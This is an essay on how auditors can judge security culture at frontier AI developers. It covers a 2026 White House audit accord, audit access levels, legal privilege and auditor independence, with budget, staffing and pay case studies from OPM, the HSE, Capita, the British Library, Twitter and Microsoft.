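1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
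2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and it carries no penalties. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

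The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. If the auditor then helps write those standards, it will end up assessing its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and points out that the accord doesn't define independence or who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from strict qualifications, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the two-page document. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

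For security culture, the scope is the more serious weakness. The accord treats cybersecurity mainly as something a model might threaten, and it commits the companies to preventing their models from hacking other people's systems. As reported, none of the four layers mentions stopping an outsider or an employee from stealing a model. A company could hire an auditor on time, cooperate fully and get a favorable report that doesn't cover its own defenses. Readers of the first accord audits should therefore check what each audit covered before they read its conclusion.

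The accord should still make later audits easier. From early 2027, there ought to be an internal team with a list of findings and a board committee with minutes. An auditor can ask for the findings and the minutes, and would also learn something if the committee had never met.

### How much the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit supports, given what access the auditor had and how much the auditor relied on the company's word. The levels apply to audits in general, and the third column below shows what conclusions about security culture each would support.

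| Level | Basis for the audit | What it could support about security culture | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on the company's information, mostly about a particular system | That one system has lapses which might have a cultural cause | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | That decisions in several teams follow a pattern, if the records are complete | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
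| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | That the pattern also holds in areas the company would not have volunteered | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | That reassuring evidence is genuine | Not yet |

An auditor needs roughly AAL-2 to reach a finding about culture. At AAL-1, the auditor might discover that a team kept using a signing key more than two years past its retirement date, as happened at Microsoft, but would be unlikely to learn whether other teams had made similar lapses or what took priority over retiring the key. At AAL-2, the auditor can use governance records and staff interviews from across the company to compare what managers say with what they decided at the time.

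Even at AAL-2, the company could withhold a damaging memo without the auditor knowing it existed. An audit today can therefore establish a bad security culture more firmly than a good one. A company has no reason to forge a record of its own negligence, so damaging evidence is fairly trustworthy at any level. Reassuring evidence could come from honest work or careful selection, and an auditor can't fully rule out selection until AAL-4 becomes possible.

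Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They would check fast-changing things, such as software settings, continuously, and slower-changing ones, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A serious incident or major release would trigger another review. A merger or a change of chief executive would also be a sensible trigger for reviewing culture, since either can alter priorities before any written policy changes.

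### Judging from public information

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers without needing their permission. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public material such as research papers and from a survey sent to the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

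| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

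The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest overall scores. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer. But answering also gave the graders evidence they would otherwise have lacked, and engagement with the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The ranking therefore partly measures openness, which is useful to know but different from security.

The index is an even less direct guide to security culture. None of its 37 indicators is mainly about protecting models from theft. The governance domain comes closest to culture, and three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or an A was averaged with an F.

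Public evidence works best when a company's conduct becomes public as well as its policy. The reviewers, for instance, rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, they found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' consent. An auditor with records of a few disputed releases could probably find out in a day.

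Still, unlike a commissioned audit, an index applies the same indicators to every company, and no company can cancel it or choose its questions. It is most useful to an auditor before the engagement begins, as a source of public claims to test and of comparisons that one company's files can't supply.

### The case for internal audit

An internal audit function checks the work of other departments and reports to the board instead of the managers it checks. The White House accord's internal team could become one. The European code also has a role for internal audit, since Measure 8.1 includes responsibility for giving the board assurance that the company's risk management is adequate.

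Much of the evidence about culture takes time to appear, and an outside auditor may be there for only a few weeks. Internal auditors have time to learn which meetings people actually make decisions in, even if the organization chart suggests otherwise, and to see a team promise a repair in March, then postpone it in June and again in September. They can also see sensitive records without the company having to trust another firm. At Microsoft, an internal audit team that kept a list of suspended safeguards would probably have asked in 2022 why nobody was replacing the consumer signing keys.

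Because internal auditors are employees, they may want to move into the departments they criticize, and the chief executive may have more influence over their budget than the board does. They can also become so used to the company's habits that they stop noticing them. These are good reasons to hire an outside auditor as well, and to have that auditor examine how the company treats its internal auditors.

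An outside auditor can test internal audit's work by checking whether some of the findings marked as fixed really are, and by reading the findings that managers rejected. If the outside auditor relies on internal audit for part of its conclusion, it should disclose this, because that part depends indirectly on the company's own account.

### What to ask for

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power, among other things. For security culture, a first request should include:

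- Budget requests and refusals. The request shows what the security team thought it needed, and the reply shows what managers preferred to fund. An approved budget alone reveals neither. The auditor should ask for early drafts too, because teams learn to stop requesting things they never get.
- Risk acceptances. These show whether the company knew of a weakness, who agreed to leave it in place, and for how long. Repeated extensions suggest that the end dates mean little. If there are hardly any, the company may have few weaknesses, or it may not be recording its decisions.
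- Release decision records. These show whether anyone raised a security objection before a launch and what happened next. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI sped up testing without appropriate security checks months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor shouldn't have to depend on a leak to find records like these.
- Board minutes and the papers behind them. They show what directors heard and how often security came up before anything went wrong. Minutes are often brief and cautious, so the papers usually tell more.
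- Pay plans. These show which results earn managers a bonus, and whether a security failure can reduce it. The auditor also needs the actual payments, because a plan may allow for a reduction that nobody has ever applied.
- Incident logs. These show how quickly the company noticed problems and whether the same kind kept coming back. A short log may mean good defenses or poor detection. The AI task force told developers in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the auditor can compare the log with what the company told the government.

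How the auditor chooses from these files matters as much as the list. Suppose a company overrode a security objection in one release decision out of ten. If the auditor picks 30 decisions at random, the sample will include at least one such case about 96 percent of the time. If the company picks the 30, the sample may include none. The auditor should therefore ask for an index of all the records of each kind and choose from it. It should also check the index for missing decisions against another source, such as the list of releases customers received.

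### Legal privilege

American companies can usually withhold confidential communications with lawyers for the purpose of getting legal advice, as well as documents prepared because they expect a lawsuit. Microsoft relied on attorney-client privilege, the first of these protections, when it declined to describe its deliberations over the uncorrected blog post. Privilege is a problem for auditors because they can't tell from outside whether a company is invoking it honestly or using it as an excuse.

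A company can have an honest reason to withhold a privileged document from an outside auditor, because sharing it can make it available to the company's opponents in court. After the 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit. By then the bank had also shared the report with regulators and its accountant. Companies have since had good reason to circulate such reports less and put fewer candid judgments in them.

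Legal privilege protects communications, not the facts they discuss. If a key wasn't replaced, the auditor needs to know when it was due for replacement, who put this off and what else the team was doing. It usually doesn't need a lawyer's memo about the key. The contract can specify that ordinary business records, such as repair tickets and budgets, can't be withheld just because someone copied in a lawyer. It can also require the company to list each document it withholds, with the date, authors and general subject. If the lawyers hold every record of the company's decisions to accept risks, the auditor should report that it couldn't assess how the company makes those decisions.

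Congress could also let AI developers show privileged material to accredited auditors without giving up the privilege against anyone else, as federal law already lets banks do with their regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as injured people can still sue.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company has a reason to keep the company happy. The auditor can do this without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, describing a serious weakness as an opportunity for improvement, or giving the company time to fix problems before the report comes out.

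There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing how auditors are appointed, paid and checked helps. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were far more likely to report the truth than those whom factories hired in the usual way, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pay. Judgments about security culture are also harder to recheck than smokestack readings, so there may be no later check to catch an overly lenient conclusion. That makes random assignment and pooled pay more attractive for culture audits.

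Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they would standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Desai also proposes disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review. The accord requires none of this, so for now a careful reader has to ask who chose the auditor, what else it sells to the company, and whether it hopes to be hired again.

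### Confidentiality

An AI developer has more reason for secrecy than most companies. A complete audit file would list the developer's unfixed weaknesses in one place, and the auditor's network may be easier to break into than the developer's.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarize records that are too sensitive to share. A company that controls the summarizing system could influence what it leaves out, so someone from the audit team should compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

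Evidence about culture is easier to share than most security evidence. For example, an auditor needs to know that a serious flaw stayed open for 14 months and that a vice president extended the deadline three times, but neither the auditor nor the reader needs to know how to exploit the flaw. The company can remove the technical details and leave the dates, the severity, the decision and the reason. If it wants to remove those too, it probably has a motive other than protecting its systems.

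The board and executives can receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. Before publication, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors, which would answer Microsoft's complaint that it never got to contest what its rivals had told the review board. The company shouldn't have a veto over the conclusions. The contract should also let the auditor publish the audit's scope, any requests the company refused, and whether the auditor resigned. Otherwise a company that dislikes how an audit is going can end it without anyone outside knowing that it began.

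## Examining budgets and staffing

An organization that puts security behind other goals will usually spend too little on it, so budgets are a natural place for an auditor to start, but they are easy to misread. Of the four reviews in this section, only the one on a US government agency relied on security spending figures. The other three used headcounts, response times and postponed purchases, which are mostly better evidence.

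### Spending and what it protects

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including background-check files for security clearances. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen data on more than 20 million people. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach and that its leaders had failed to prioritize resources for cybersecurity. The committee's majority called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*.

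OPM's cybersecurity spending looks poor next to that of other agencies. According to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016), OPM spent $2 million in 2015 on preventing malicious activity, while the Department of Agriculture spent $39 million. In the committee's comparison, only the Small Business Administration spent as little on prevention.

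But Agriculture had roughly 100,000 employees and OPM about 5,000, so both spent around $400 per employee. OPM's spending was low relative to the value of the data it held. Two million dollars comes to about 10 cents for each person whose data the hackers took, and those files included some of the most useful material a foreign intelligence service could want. An auditor who judges security budgets by headcount or revenue would miss this.

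The $2 million figure is also for federal fiscal year 2015, which began in October 2014. The hackers had already copied the background check files that summer, so the figure can't explain that theft, although it suggests that spending had been low for some time.

SecurityWeek reports that OPM's inspector general had called the agency's systems highly vulnerable since at least 2005. In testimony to Congress, the inspector general's office traced some of the then-current weaknesses back to fiscal 2007 and said they might have led to the breaches. According to FedSmith's *New report details the extent of damage done by OPM data breaches* (2016), the committee argued that basic, required controls and a faster rollout of new security tools would have delayed or limited the theft and might have prevented it. That argument supports better controls more strongly than it supports more money, because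 some basic controls are cheap, and an agency that ignores its inspector general for a decade may not have used a bigger budget well.

Representative Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the report failed to account for OPM's contractors. Contractors also matter to the budget comparison, because they may pay for security that doesn't appear in the agency's accounts. OPM also kept and used a company's security software after a demonstration without paying for it, which the committee believed broke federal spending law.

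### Too few people to answer the alarms

It is often easier to connect a breach to staffing than to spending. On March 18, 2021, someone at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) opened a malicious spreadsheet. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network before they encrypted the HSE's systems on May 14. The HSE shut down all its IT, doctors went back to pen and paper, and more than half of the country's acute hospitals canceled some services.

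The HSE and the organizations it funded had over 130,000 staff. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) found that about 350 of them worked in central IT and about 15 in cybersecurity, two of whom were students. That is roughly one security worker for every 4,700 computers and other devices. PwC judged that the 15 lacked the expertise for the job. No senior person was in charge of cybersecurity.

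The shortage plausibly mattered because the HSE had several chances to notice the attack. A hospital passed on alerts on May 12, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats on May 13. Neither message led to an investigation. The same day, one hospital and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks. So these attackers could be stopped, although PwC did not compare how many security staff each organization had.

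PwC was more cautious about judging spending. In 2021 the HSE budgeted about €200 million for IT, or 0.9 percent of its total budget of nearly €22 billion. PwC described an IT system that had lacked investment for many years, and interviewees complained that money went to new projects and features instead of maintenance. But the review's scope did not include whether past spending was appropriate. The HSE also depended on the government for funding, so an auditor would want to know whether its managers had asked for more and been refused. If they had, the priorities at fault were partly the government's.

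The HSE's risk register is firmer evidence. The HSE had listed cybersecurity there as a high risk since early 2019, and by the time of the attack it put the likelihood of serious trouble at 75 percent. A board committee reviewed the risk in September 2020, which led to a revised plan. Several of the plan's actions were not due until after the attack, and those the HSE had finished made no material difference to the risk.

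Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions, offers the best-documented link between staffing and harm. Hackers stole data on about 6.7 million people from it in March 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined it £14 million and published its reasoning in the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025). The sequence was:

1. An employee downloaded a malicious file, and within ten minutes Capita's software raised a high-priority alert.
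2. Capita aimed to respond to 95 percent of such alerts within an hour.
3. Just over four hours after getting in, the attackers had taken over a powerful administrator account.
4. After 58 hours, Capita cut the infected computer off from its network.

The ICO found that if Capita had responded within four hours, it would probably have confined the attack to one device. Capita often had only one analyst on a shift, when three would have been typical for a company its size.

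Capita replied that it had been dealing with an unusual number of alerts. The daily number of high-priority alerts in March was indeed double the recent average, but that surge can't explain delays that began months earlier. Capita had answered fewer than 30 percent of these alerts on time since November, and its worst month was January, at 19 percent, when there were far fewer alerts.

Understaffing may not be the whole explanation. The ICO mentioned poor training and inefficient processes as other possible causes, and Capita's security software could reportedly isolate a computer with one click if set up correctly. The figure of three analysts is also rough. It relies on industry studies suggesting that a team handling about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift, depending on its tools and experience, but the public notice doesn't give the number of alerts Capita received.

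Even a small shortage of analysts can cause long delays. Suppose 80 alerts arrive each day and the analysts on duty can handle 60. After ten days, 200 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days unless someone moves it up the queue. An auditor should therefore look at how the backlog is changing as well as how many people work on it.

### Money that arrives too late

Capita's managers knew their monitoring team was struggling. Someone requested more funding in September 2022, and the company approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack. But according to a later internal report, there was often still only one analyst per shift until November 2023, about ten months after the approval. An auditor who visited in February 2023 would have found an approved plan and could easily have marked the problem as solved.

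The ICO also considered whether Capita could have afforded to act sooner. It reasoned that Capita could, because the company more than doubled its number of analysts by early 2024. This is sensible but not conclusive, since a breach changes what managers are willing to cut. (Staffing wasn't the only known problem. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) adds that people had flagged the weak separation of administrator accounts at least three times.)

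The British Library made a similar mistake with a purchase. In October 2023 a ransomware gang copied about 600 gigabytes of its files and destroyed many of its servers. The library's own review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024), traces part of the problem to a decision in 2020. That year the library introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for email and other cloud services, but left out the servers on its own premises for reasons of "practicality, cost and impact on ongoing Library programmes."

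Auditors will rarely find a clearer record of an organization putting other goals ahead of security. Staff identified the lack of multi-factor authentication as a risk at the time, though the library now thinks it may have underestimated the consequences. The first unauthorized access that investigators detected was on a server without it. The library thinks this probably helped the attackers get in, but can't be certain because they destroyed so much evidence. The ICO's *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) is more definite, attributing the escalation of the attack to an administrator account without multi-factor authentication.

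The library's staff shortages also made it easier to attack. It relied more on outside contractors partly because it lacked staff and skills, and each contractor needed access to its network. In late 2022 an internal group flagged the growing difficulty of managing that access. The library planned a review for 2024 but was attacked before then. Its technology department was overstretched, and the library expected to struggle to recruit security staff unless it changed their pay.

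The library also had more to protect from 2013, when it became responsible for collecting and preserving digital publications. It paid for the necessary systems from its core funds, so it kept some old systems longer than it had intended. This can happen even when managers care about security, and the board had already set aside money for more secure infrastructure before the attack. The review gives no figure for security spending, but it is better evidence of priorities than OPM's $2 million because it records what the library chose not to buy and why.

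### Four ratios

These cases suggest four ratios that an auditor could use as indicators of security culture. Ratios are more useful than totals because almost every total goes up at a fast-growing company.

| Ratio | How to calculate it | Example from the reviews | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Security spending divided by a measure of what it protects, such as records or accounts with sensitive access | OPM spent about 10 cents on prevention per person affected | Some controls protect 1,000 accounts as cheaply as 100 |
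| Refusal rate | Security funding refused divided by security funding requested | The British Library left its own servers out of a new login system, partly because of cost | Teams may stop asking, or ask for more than they need |
| Fill rate | Security posts filled divided by security posts approved | The HSE had about 15 security staff, which would be too few even if every post was full | The number of approved posts may be far too low |
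| Funding delay | Days from a critical finding to approved funding, divided by the days company policy allows | Capita took about four months to approve more money for monitoring | Approved money protects nothing until someone spends it |

To assess coverage, the auditor should also compare growth in security spending with growth in exposure. If spending grows by 50 percent while the number of sensitive accounts doubles, spending per account falls by a quarter. As with peer comparison, the auditor should choose the measure of exposure before seeing the results.

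Every department has some requests refused, so the auditor should compare the refusal rate for security with the rates for other departments. If a company refuses 40 percent of security requests but only 10 percent of requests from product teams, it has shown that it values the product requests more, at least at the margin. The auditor should count partial refusals and indefinite postponements as well as outright rejections.

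The auditor should measure workload as well as the fill rate. At Capita, for example, the share of alerts that staff answered on time showed a staff shortage, whether or not every post was filled. The auditor should also check whether security posts stay empty longer than comparable engineering posts. If they do, the company may be paying security staff less or letting managers postpone hiring them.

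A company can understate its funding delays by counting only the findings it has funded. If it funded four of ten critical findings within 30 days and has left the other six waiting for more than a year, it would report a delay of under 30 days, when the median is more than a year. The auditor should include findings that are still waiting for funding, and should separately measure how long it takes to get from approved funding to a working control.

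### Why total spending misleads

Companies like to announce how much they spend on security, but the total is a poor guide to their priorities. For one thing, it tends to jump after a disaster. The HSE expected its IT operating budget to rise from €82 million in 2021 to €140 million in 2022. Part of that increase might reflect better priorities and part is the bill for years of neglect, and the total can't separate them. (Nor is it safe to assume that spending buys protection. The Intercept cites a study from the Mercatus Center, which found that US government spending on cybersecurity had risen without stemming the growth in breaches.)

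Reclassifying IT costs as security can also make a budget misleading. PwC warned that core IT spending and cybersecurity investment can be hard to separate, and gave the upgrade to Windows 10 as an example. The HSE had more than 30,000 workstations running Windows 7, which Microsoft no longer supported. Upgrading them would make the HSE safer, but it would eventually have had to replace the old software for other reasons. If an organization books the whole upgrade as security, its security spending rises sharply even if nobody has given security a higher priority. The same goes for new laptops, backup systems and fraud prevention.

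Security headcounts can grow in the same way. Capita monitored its own network and also sold security monitoring to other organizations, so a count of security staff at such a company could include people who protect its customers. At an AI developer, the count might include researchers who build AI tools for finding flaws in other people's software, which is valuable work but doesn't stop anyone from stealing the company's models.

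An auditor can deal with much of this by recalculating past years using the current definition of security spending. It should also pick budget items at random and ask who paid for each one the year before and which weakness would return if the spending stopped. If nobody can name a weakness, the item probably belongs in another budget.

### Compute and senior researchers

A frontier AI developer may be able to raise billions of dollars and still not have enough computing power, or compute, for everyone who wants it. Few people know its systems well enough to redesign them. A generous cash budget may be of little use to a team that can't get compute or these people.

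Safety teams need compute to run experiments on models. Security teams need less, but some of their controls slow down everyone else's work. For example, a control that slows a $1 billion training run by 2 percent costs about $20 million in compute. That cost is unlikely to appear in the security budget. If managers reject the control to avoid the delay, there will be no refused budget request either, and the only evidence may be an argument between engineers.

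An auditor should therefore ask for records of compute requests, including how much each team asked for, what it received and how long it waited. Priority matters as much as quantity, because a team could have a large allocation on paper but lose access whenever a product team is preparing a launch. The auditor therefore needs records of interrupted jobs too. It can also compare the weeks that managers assigned senior staff to security or safety with the weeks those staff actually spent on it.

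OpenAI provides the best-known example of a compute promise. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that date, over four years. (This was a promise about safety, but an auditor would check a promise about security in the same way.)

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." A few days later Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing chips. Anonymous claims are harder to check, and people who leave after a dispute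 may remember it selectively. But Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name, and the company's allocation records would show how much compute the team received.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This made the promise sound bigger, because the 20 percent no longer applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But it also made the promise much easier to keep, because safety work by any team could count toward it.

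Even the original wording allowed safety's share of compute to shrink. Suppose a company that can use 100 units of compute a year promises its safety team 20 units over four years and delivers five each year. If the company's total use doubles annually, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, the team's share falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. The company would keep its promise even though the team received only 20 of the 1,500 units used over the four years, or 1.3 percent. A promise that an auditor can check would define which compute counts, how much the company will deliver each year, and which work qualifies.

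Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 should help auditors with the denominators of these ratios. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish audited accounts and can be sued over material errors in its offering documents, so those figures deserve more trust than figures in a blog post. They can include totals for revenue, research and development, and commitments to buy compute. But accounting rules don't require a company to report security or safety spending separately. American public companies must describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, but they don't have to state a budget. So auditors will usually need internal records for the numerators, unless a company volunteers the figures.

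### Work that also improves the product

Much safety work also makes a model more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can prevent accidents, and customers pay for that reliability. Security work can also serve a commercial purpose. For example, a system that records who used a model can help a developer catch intruders and bill customers.

An auditor assessing how well protected the company is should count this work in full, since a log is just as useful when it also serves another purpose. But shared work is weak evidence about culture, because the company might have done it anyway. Priorities show most clearly when security or safety takes resources and brings no commercial benefit.

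The auditor can report a range. Suppose a company uses 4 percent of its compute on work only for safety, and another 16 percent on work that serves both safety and product quality. The company can fairly claim that up to 20 percent of its compute contributes to safety, but only the 4 percent is good evidence that it will fund work for safety alone. To sort the projects, the auditor can ask what would have happened to each one without a commercial benefit, and look for a document written before the project began that supports the answer. Budget cuts are another test. If the company protects the shared projects and cuts the dedicated ones, the 20 percent was mostly for the product.

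### A worked example

A hypothetical AI developer announces that it has doubled its security spending. The auditor measures the developer's exposure by counting the accounts, held by people or AI agents, that can reach the weights of its unreleased models.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported security spending | $50 million | $100 million |
| Costs moved from the general IT budget | None | $20 million |
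| Spending by the Year 1 definition | $50 million | $80 million |
| Accounts that can reach the weights | 500 | 1,600 |
| Spending per account, by the Year 1 definition | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Security funding refused | $10 million of $60 million (17%) | $45 million of $125 million (36%) |
| Security posts filled | 90 of 100 (90%) | 126 of 180 (70%) |

After removing the reclassified costs, the auditor finds that spending rose by 60 percent while the number of accounts more than tripled. Spending per account therefore fell by half. The company has added 36 security staff, but each member of the security staff now has about 13 accounts to watch over, up from fewer than six.

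The company could reasonably object that the cost of protection doesn't have to rise in proportion to the number of accounts. Suppose that $30 million of its Year 1 spending went on things like a monitoring system, which costs the same however many accounts there are, and the other $20 million rose with the number of accounts, at $40,000 each. Maintaining the same protection in Year 2 would then cost $94 million. Spending of $80 million would be about 15 percent too low, which is much less alarming than a fall of half. But moving $20 million between budgets would still have hidden the shortfall, because the reported $100 million is more than the $94 million needed.

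The auditor still has to find out why protection fell behind. The company may have been short of money if it refused 36 percent of requests from every department, but if it refused only 10 percent of requests from product teams, it had the money and preferred to spend it on products. The 54 empty posts need a similar comparison, because they could result from a nationwide shortage of security engineers or from the company offering them too little. The company also chose to let 1,100 more accounts reach the weights. The auditor should ask whether anyone proposed removing the accounts that didn't need access, since that might have restored much of the lost protection at very little cost.

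## Examining pay, promotion and the power to stop a release

The number of accounts at that hypothetical developer could triple without any manager being careless. A manager who earns a bonus for finishing a model on time, and nothing for removing access that people no longer need, will probably approve the accounts. Incentives like these help explain why people keep making the same choice, and others can overrule that choice only if they have the authority.

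A bonus formula is one of the few places where a company puts numbers on its priorities. An auditor should examine the formula's design as well as compare it with the actual payments. After hackers stole data on about 148 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company added a measure of security performance that could lower executives' bonuses but not raise them, so executives couldn't make up for a bad year in sales by meeting an easy security target.

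Most engineers probably care more about promotion than about pay. An auditor can read a random sample of successful promotion cases and count how many were based mainly on launching something and how many on fixing or preventing problems. If engineers spend a third of their time on maintenance but almost nobody gets promoted for it, ambitious engineers will avoid it.

The security chief's place in the hierarchy is harder to interpret. A chief who reports to the head of IT has to request repairs from someone the company judges on cost and reliability. But at Equifax the security chief reported to the top lawyer, and House investigators found that this had left security and IT poorly coordinated. Auditors can learn more from who sets the security chief's pay, who can fire the chief, and how the chief's last few disagreements with product managers ended.

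### Bonuses at Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter from late 2020 and reported directly to the chief executive. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July, he sent a disclosure to American regulators and the Justice Department, and the Washington Post and CNN reported on it in August. The disclosure alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing daily users, but nothing explicitly for reducing spam. It also alleged that about half of the company's servers ran outdated software.

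Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance. It called the disclosure a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and said security and privacy had long been priorities across the company.

The claim about bonuses remains an allegation. Zatko testified about Twitter's security under oath to a Senate committee, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but he had been dismissed and Twitter stood accused, so each had a reason to discredit the other. An auditor could easily check the bonus formula, because American public companies must describe how they pay their top executives.

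Even if true, the claim is weak evidence about security. Consumer internet companies commonly reward growth, so the formula may not distinguish Twitter from more careful companies. It is also more relevant to spam than to old servers. To connect the formula to the servers, an auditor would need to find a case where someone put off repairing them to work on growth.

### A login flaw at Microsoft

ProPublica's June 2024 account of Microsoft includes a decision of this kind. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, had found a weakness in a login product. The product let employees log in once, on their employer's own server, and then use cloud services. An attacker who took over that server could forge logins for any employee and enter the cloud almost without a trace.

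Harris told ProPublica that product managers rejected a temporary fix that would have made customers log in separately to the cloud. He said they also didn't want to warn customers publicly. One concern was that the federal government was about to spend heavily on cloud computing and might take its business elsewhere. Harris left in August 2020. A few months later, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds campaign.

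Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that protecting customers was always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched "the industry consensus." The assessment has some merit, because an attacker had to break into the customer's server first. It is a less convincing reason for not warning customers, since another security company described the technique publicly in 2017.

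ProPublica's account is better supported than the claim about Twitter's bonuses, because its reporters also interviewed people who had worked with Harris. But the evidence about motives comes mainly from memories of meetings held years earlier. An email from that time mentioning the government contract would be much stronger evidence.

The article also cites Nate Warfield, who had worked in Microsoft's security response center and said that releasing something new in the company's cloud service would get you promoted and fixing security bugs would not. This is one former employee's opinion, but a sample of promotion cases could test it.

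Microsoft also made money from selling security. In *Microsoft’s Security Chickens Have Come Home to Roost*, Naraine puts its security revenue at $20 billion a year and complains that it reserved important protections for expensive licenses. Naraine gives no example of a manager leaving a flaw unfixed to sell a product. An auditor could look for one by checking whether the people who decide which protections are free also have sales targets.

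### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, promising faster repairs to its cloud, better management of signing keys and safer default settings. The announcement came five months before the Cyber Safety Review Board published its finding that the company's security culture was inadequate, so the board was not responsible for all of the changes that followed.

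Microsoft expanded the initiative in May 2024. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Bill Gates had in 2002. In August the company made security part of every employee's performance review and said managers would consider it when deciding raises, bonuses and promotions.

Microsoft also changed executive pay. From July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' annual bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. This may be a small share of their total pay. If, for example, individual performance determines 30 percent of an executive's bonus, and the bonus is a tenth of total pay because the rest is mostly shares, then security determines 1 percent of total pay.

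At Nadella's request, the board reduced the chief executive's cash bonus for the year to June 2024 to $5.2 million, from about $10.7 million. Total pay still rose by 63 percent, from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, largely because of stock awards. The reduction cost Nadella about 6.5 percent of what the total would otherwise have been. Nadella was publicly acknowledging responsibility after two embarrassing breaches and a congressional hearing. An auditor would learn more from a year without a scandal, when the board had to decide whether to reduce a bonus over a lapse that nobody outside the company had noticed.

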